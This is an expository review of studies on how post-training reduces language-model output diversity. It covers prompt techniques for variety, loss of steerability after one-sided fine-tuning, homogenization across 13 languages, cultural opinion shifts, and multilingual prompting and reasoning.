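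Asking for creativity probably works poorly for stories because the model writes each one in a new conversation. It has no access to its earlier stories, so the same request can lead to the same unusual plot every time.

Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by either asking for five different answers at once or repeatedly asking for another answer while the earlier ones stayed in the conversation. They also tried versions that named what should change, which for creative writing were tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. The table shows how many of the five answers were distinct for 45 creative requests.

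| Model | Separate answers | "Different" answers in one list | Follow-up for a "different" answer | Follow-up naming what to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.40 | 2.96 | 2.44 | 3.31 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.24 | 3.05 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.87 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 3.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.00 | 2.96 | 1.71 | 2.04 |

The larger models can therefore write many stories and poems that they rarely produce by default. The evidence is even clearer for requests with several right answers, such as naming an African capital. GPT-4o's separate answers contained 1.5 different correct answers on average, while its lists contained five. Post-training had made the other answers unlikely, but the model could still give them when asked for a list.

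Mistral is an exception. Asking it for something different in a follow-up produced less varied creative answers than sampling separately did, perhaps because the model copied from its earlier answers in the conversation. It also chose the wrong type for more than half of the requests, so the instructions on what to vary often didn't fit the task.

The gains from naming what to vary may be inflated, because the request and the judge used nearly the same words. If a model is told to change the tone and changes nothing else, the judge can count the result as a different answer even though the plot is the same. The experiments included no base models, so they don't show how much of the diversity lost in post-training the prompts recovered.

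Quality also fell, though Jain and colleagues consider the loss negligible. They had the judges score answers from 1 to 5 against a checklist for each prompt. When GPT-4o wrote lists with instructions that named what to vary, its score fell only from 4.78 to 4.45 on creative writing, but from 4.66 to 3.66 on practical and design problems and from 4.41 to 3.39 on factual overviews. Length may explain part of the drop, because the five answers in a list shared the 1,024-token limit that normally applied to each answer.

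Asking for variety is also a poor default for factual questions. When follow-ups asked for a "different" response to requests with one right answer, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.19 conflicting answers. Telling it in the follow-up that only one answer was correct reduced this to 1.06. But even when GPT-4o listed five matching answers to a SimpleQA question, they were right only about 28% of the time.

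Asking for a list increases the variety one user sees more than the variety across all users. If everyone who asks for five story ideas gets the same five, each person has a choice, but the group as a whole still has only five ideas. Measuring variety across users would require comparing many separate lists generated from the same prompt.

Verbalized sampling, a technique from 2025, is meant to address this. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and then the user or a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The tuned model in the earlier flower example nearly always answered "rose" and had 1.6 effective answers. If asked for a distribution, it might write rose 40%, tulip 25%, daisy 20% and orchid 15%. Drawing from that list gives 3.7 effective answers, but the gain disappears if the user always takes the first flower. The model also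 generates the probabilities as text, so they may not match its own token probabilities or how often people would choose each flower.

A persona changes the prompt, so if a researcher asks for a story by a retired sailor and then for one by a teenage chess player, some of the variety comes from the researcher's choice of people. In Murthy and colleagues' colour experiment, descriptions of people didn't bring any of the models up to the human score. Personas can also misrepresent the people they describe. A 2025 paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, which Jain and colleagues cite, warns that models used in place of human participants can make the members of an identity group seem more alike than they are.

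### When asking no longer works

Training can also remove a model's ability to give an alternative on request. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default view, which it expresses when the prompt is neutral, from its steerability, its ability to take a given view when told to. A model could favour one side by default and still argue the other well.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. The actions represent opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of each model toward each end, for a total of twelve SFT runs per model. They held out all questions about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics.

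At the start, the models could usually choose either side when instructed to. Early in the first pass through the SFT data, they began choosing the trained side on nearly all held-out questions. As training continued, they also became less able to choose the opposing side when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. Both changes extended to work and family questions. The steerability measure gives credit only when a model answers correctly for both sides, so a model that always chooses the trained side scores zero even though it follows half the instructions.

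DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty increased the loss of steerability. Answers in the models' own words stayed steerable for longer. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, but this ability declined with further training.

To find out whether steering failed because the models refused or because they didn't understand, Dierking and colleagues asked them only to identify which action expressed a given view. The models couldn't do this for most of the questions on which steering had failed. Refusal explained a smaller share of the failures.

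The training was deliberately one-sided, with every example favouring the same end of a value, whereas developers normally train assistants on many goals and values at once. The paper shows that one-sided training can reduce steerability, but not how much steerability released models have lost.

The loss was also reversible. Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama 3.1 models, whose steerability was near zero, and briefly trained them to recognise both views. Steerability on held-out questions rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Similar wording in the recognition and steering prompts may have helped. But such a quick recovery suggests the models still had much of the knowledge they needed, even though instructions in the prompt no longer brought it out.

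## Does the loss hold outside English and across cultures?

Nearly all the experiments described so far used English prompts. Much of the tuning data is also in English, so a model might keep more of its variety when it answers in Russian or Japanese. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) investigated the same question as Jiang and colleagues' English survey, but in 13 languages, and found that assistants were repetitive in all of them.

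### Thirteen languages

Davey and colleagues chose 30 open-ended prompts per language, 390 in total, from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote in many languages. Most of the prompts had about three human answers. They tested 23 open-weight models from five families (OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Aya Expanse), with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. Each model generated 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

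Two answers to the same prompt had a mean cosine similarity of 0.857 if they came from one model, 0.750 if they came from two different models, and 0.657 if they came from two people. The homogenization gap, which is the difference between one model and two people, was 0.200, and it was positive in every language and for every model. Slightly more than half of it (0.107) is the difference between asking one model twice and asking two models. The other 0.093 is the difference between two models and two people, which is the fairer comparison because each volunteer answered a prompt only once. Davey and colleagues defend the larger figure by arguing that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same model.

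Embedding models can place texts in some languages closer together than texts in others, whatever the texts say. To check for this, the team repeated the comparison of one model with different people using two more embedding models and a measure of character overlap. Character overlap is the number of different four-character sequences that two answers share, divided by the number that occur in either. For example, "river" contains "rive" and "iver", and "rivers" adds "vers", so the two words score 2/3. The gap was positive in all 13 languages on every measure:

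| Measure of similarity | Same model | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main embedding model (OpenAI) | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| Character overlap | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Character overlap, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 | 0.138 |

The last row compares only the first 500 characters of each answer, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. This cut shortened 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of the human ones, so the row mostly compares the openings of long answers with complete short ones. Five of the eight Qwen3 models also wrote out their reasoning first, and Davey and colleagues scored that text as part of the answer. For those models, the first 500 characters are probably all reasoning, and stock phrases there could raise the similarity. The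 other 18 models don't have this problem, and they still repeated themselves more than people did.

Basque was the only language in which two people's answers were more alike than two different models' answers. Repeated answers from one model were still more alike than people's answers, but the gap was only 0.076, and only 0.001 when measured by character overlap.

Basque has the smallest gap on every measure, but the order of the other languages is less certain. Russian has the largest gap on the main embedding measure (0.270) and only the eighth largest on character overlap. Volunteers wrote the prompts in their own languages instead of translating a common set, so some of the variation between languages may come from the topics they asked about.

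### Better command of a language, more repetition

Davey and colleagues used a regression to look for what predicts the size of the gap. It covers 21 of the models and leaves out English:

gap = b₀ + b₁ · skill + b₂ · resources + b₃ · tokenization + b₄ · morphology + uₘ + vₗ + error

Here uₘ and vₗ give each model and each language its own baseline. The four predictors are:

- Skill is how closely a model's translations of 1,012 English sentences match reference translations in the language.
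- Resources is the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia articles in the language.
- Tokenization is how many tokens the model needs for a text, relative to the same text in English. Basque needs about 1.8 times as many.
- Morphology is the share of different words in a sample text, which is higher in languages with many word forms.

Only skill predicted the gap consistently. The gap was 0.036 to 0.039 larger for each standard deviation increase in skill, depending on the embedding model, which is about a fifth of the average gap. The other three predictors were not statistically significant in the main analyses.

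This is weak evidence that the other properties have no effect. Resources and morphology vary only between languages, and the regression with all four predictors covers just ten languages because the team had no morphology score for Chinese or Japanese. On the main embedding measure, the coefficient for resources was 0.023, nearly two-thirds of the coefficient for skill, but ten languages are too few to estimate it precisely.

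Skill also explains differences between models within a language better than differences between languages. Across languages, the correlation between skill and the gap, each averaged over models, was only 0.06, so skill can't explain why the average gap is larger in Russian than in Brazilian Portuguese.

Davey and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between performance and diversity, and warn that repetition may grow as models improve in more languages. They don't claim that skill causes repetition. More skilled models often also differ in size and training, and the baselines in the regression don't fully account for these differences. They also suggest that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models were more varied because their developers tuned them less heavily, but they did not test this.

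### When broken text passes for variety

Davey and colleagues read the Japanese and Basque outputs of Gemma 3's two smallest models, with 270 million and one billion parameters, and found incoherent strings of characters. These strings had lowered the average similarity, which made the models look unusually diverse in both languages.

The same problem affected the comparison of different models. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, only eight gave answers less alike than two people's answers. All eight included Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, the two models whose non-English text broke down.

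Broken text could also produce the link between skill and repetition. A model that barely knows Basque will translate badly and write incoherent answers, which makes it look both unskilled and varied. To test this, the team used a program that identifies the language of a text, and calculated the share of each model's answers that were in the language of the prompt. They then repeated the regression in two ways, without the morphology predictor so that Chinese and Japanese could be included:

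| Version of the regression | Coefficient for skill |
|---|---|
| All 252 combinations of model and language | 0.038 to 0.041 |
| Only the 230 with at least 80% of answers in the right language | 0.043 to 0.044 |
| All 252, with the share in the right language as an extra predictor | 0.023 to 0.029 |

Excluding the worst cases raised the coefficient slightly, so answers in the wrong language don't explain the whole result. But controlling for the share of answers in the right language lowered the coefficient by about 30% to 40%, which suggests that broken text explains part of the result.

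The test doesn't rule out a larger role for incoherence, because a language identifier can recognise a text as Basque even if it makes no sense. In these models, translation skill was almost unrelated to the share of answers in the right language (a correlation of 0.15), so a model could stay in the right language and still use it poorly. Native speakers would have to rate a sample of the answers to show how much of the remaining link comes from incoherence.

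### Base models in other languages

Developers had already tuned all 23 models, so the study measures how repetitive assistants are compared with people, but not what tuning changed. Based on their results, Davey and colleagues reject the idea that mode collapse comes only from English-centred pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Tuning could still be the cause, because tuning in one language can affect output in others.

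Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, was significantly worse than its base model at finding answers in a passage in six of nine test languages. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English. Tuning in English could also make answers in other languages more alike, but this experiment measured only accuracy.

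Few studies seem to compare the diversity of base and tuned models outside English. One reason may be that many base models write poorly in other languages. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had this problem in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, which compared 16 models in English and Czech. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human-written text and compared the style of its continuation with that of the original continuation. They measured features such as how narrative or informal a text is.

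In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human style overall. In Czech, most base models repeated fragments or switched to English. The only one the researchers could examine in detail was the text-completion version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF, so it was not a true base model. The best model in Czech was about as far from the human style as the worst models in English.

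Milička and colleagues measured how far a model's style moves from an author's, rather than how much several answers to one prompt vary. Their English results do hint at narrowing across inputs, since Llama's tuned version wrote some continuations in nearly the same style as one another, although the original texts differed. Milička and colleagues treat these as cases where the model failed at the task.

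*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned models in languages such as French and Hindi. It reports the entropy of their answers to multiple-choice questions, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the listed options. A model can become more certain of the right option without its Hindi stories becoming more alike, so this entropy doesn't establish whether fine-tuning makes open-ended writing less diverse.

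Davey and colleagues' study is also limited in its range of languages. Ten of its 13 languages are European, and Basque is the only low-resource one. It leaves out Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Indonesian and all South Asian languages. The team originally planned to cover the 10 to 20 languages with the most native speakers, but OpenAssistant was the only suitable collection they knew of with at least three human answers per prompt. A comparison of base and tuned models doesn't require human answers, so it could cover more languages, provided the base model can write them.

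### A narrower view or a more American one?

Tuning can move a model's answers toward one culture's opinions without making them less varied. Suppose 30% of Americans and 70% of Nigerians agree with a statement. If tuning lowers a model's chance of agreeing from 70% to 30%, its answers now match American opinion instead of Nigerian opinion, but they are as varied as before. If tuning instead raises the chance from 70% to 99%, the answers lose nearly all their variety without moving closer to American opinion.

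Ryan and colleagues measured how opinions move during tuning. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and compared each model's probabilities for the answer options with the responses from each country:

agreement = 1 − ½ · KL(P, M) − ½ · KL(Q, M)

P is the model's distribution, Q is the country's, and M is the average of the two. Agreement is 1 when P and Q are identical. The table shows how much more Llama 2 7B agreed with the United States than with three other countries, in percentage points:

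| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model's outputs agreed more with Nigeria than with the United States, and tuning reversed this. The other models, built on Llama 2 or Mistral, changed similarly. Agreement with Germany and Australia, relative to the United States, did not change significantly. Tuning therefore moved agreement away from some countries, and not toward the United States alone.

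The score can't fully separate such a movement from a loss of variety. Suppose 90% of Americans and 60% of Nigerians agree with another statement, and a base model agrees 70% of the time, which is closer to the Nigerian figure. If tuning only makes the model's answers less varied, so that it agrees 95% of the time, it ends up closer to the American figure even though its most common answer hasn't changed. Reporting the entropy of the model's answers alongside the agreement scores would show how often this happens.

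The change may not come from the reward model's opinions. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Starling, a tuned version of Mistral, on 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.85 with Americans' ratings in a 2023 Gallup poll. But Starling's ranking was close to the Mistral base model's and had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning leaves the base model's preferences in place on topics that the tuning prompts don't cover. Similarly, Fortier and colleagues found that the metaphors a model uses most come from pretraining.

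Surveys cover opinions, but people also ask models for names, customs and stories. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* that models asked in English to name people in various professions, such as singers to listen to, named mostly Americans. They tested only post-trained models, so the preference may come from pretraining or from the language of the question. Neither study tests whether post-training narrows the range of stories or customs a model offers when the user names a culture.

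### Asking in several languages

If the language of a question affects the answer, asking in several languages should produce more variety. Wang and colleagues asked a model the same question in English, Chinese and Japanese, each time telling it that it was an assistant who spoke that language, and combined the three answers. For comparison, they asked three reworded versions of the question in English.

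In one task, the model answered 105 questions, each asking for ten people in a given profession. GPT-4o mini labelled each person's nationality, ethnicity and region, and the score is the average entropy of these labels on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other task, the model agreed or disagreed with statements about social norms that had divided human raters. The table also includes the best score from other methods, such as a higher temperature or random personas.

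| Model | Names, English | Names, best other method | Names, three languages | Norms, English | Norms, best other method | Norms, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.315 | 0.378 | 0.415 | 0.076 | 0.150 | 0.210 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.314 | 0.363 | 0.426 | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.311 | 0.359 | 0.402 | 0.048 | 0.122 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.427 | 0.064 | 0.164 | 0.465 |

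Using three languages gave the highest score in every case. For norms, three "agree" or "disagree" answers are either unanimous or split two to one, so the score roughly measures how often they split. For GPT-4o, the share of statements with split answers rose from about one in twelve to more than one in five.

Llama 3.1 8B's answers differed between languages on about half the statements. Random answers would differ on three-quarters of them, so a high rate could mean that the model consistently expresses different views in different languages or that its answers are unreliable. Wang and colleagues checked that the models could reject nonsensical options, but that doesn't show whether the answers in Chinese match what Chinese speakers think.

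Accuracy fell only slightly. On a set of school maths problems in several languages, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B scored about 5% lower than with English prompts, and GPT-4o mini's score barely changed.

Invented people are a more serious problem, because a singer who doesn't exist still counts as Chinese in the diversity score. Wang and colleagues had people search the web for 105 of the Chinese names from each version of the prompt. When the prompt only described the assistant as a Chinese speaker, 73% of the names belonged to real people in the right profession if the prompt was in English, and 88% if it was in Chinese. Giving the assistant a name, birthplace and favourite food raised these figures to 81% and 92%. Cultural cues in English can therefore add variety that is partly made up, and prompting in the matching language reduces the problem.

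The method combines answers from different languages, so a high score doesn't mean the answers within each language are varied. A user who asks only in Chinese could still get the same ten singers every time.

### Reasoning in another language

A model can also reason in one language and answer in another. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) gave reasoning models English questions and started their reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into one of 14 other languages. The models usually kept reasoning in that language. A second inserted phrase made them give their final answers in English, so Xu and Zhang could compare all the answers in one language.

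They drew 15 answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 prompts at temperature 0.6 and counted distinct answers with the benchmark's classifier. In the mixed condition, the model reasoned in a different language for each of the 15 answers. GPT-4o mini rated each answer's quality from 0 to 100.

| Model | Distinct out of 15, English | Distinct, other languages (average) | Distinct, mixed | Quality, English | Quality, other languages (average) |
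|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 |

The language a model reasons in strongly affects how varied its answers are. Qwen3 8B gave 6.2 distinct answers when it reasoned in Hebrew but 4.4 in Chinese, hardly more than in English. Xu and Zhang averaged each model's internal activations while it reasoned in each language and measured how far each average was from the English one. Models gave a larger number of distinct answers in languages farther from English, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 depending on the model.

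Mixing languages was a safe choice when the best single language was unknown, but it didn't always give the best results. DeepSeek 14B did slightly better when it reasoned only in Tagalog. For Qwen3 8B, mixing languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at temperature 2.

Xu and Zhang describe the loss of quality as modest and see no clear tendency for languages with more varied answers to have worse ones. That holds on average, but DeepSeek 14B is an exception. Across its 14 non-English languages, I calculated a correlation of about −0.58 between distinct answers and quality from the published scores. When it reasoned in Hebrew, its quality rating fell from 95.8 to 89.2. Some of its extra variety may therefore come from weaker answers.

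Xu and Zhang also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about everyday customs and on questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They measured variety by entropy, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the values questions, mixed-language reasoning raised the score from 40.0 to 59.0 for Qwen3 8B and from 40.1 to 50.4 for Qwen3 32B. Asking Qwen3 32B for novel answers did better, at 53.4, which contradicts the paper's statement that mixing languages always came first. On the customs questions, the gains were smaller, between 4 and 9 points.

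Higher entropy on the values questions doesn't necessarily make a model more representative, because a model that answered at random would get close to the maximum score. To find out whether the added answers reflect real differences between cultures, one would have to compare their frequencies with each country's survey responses.
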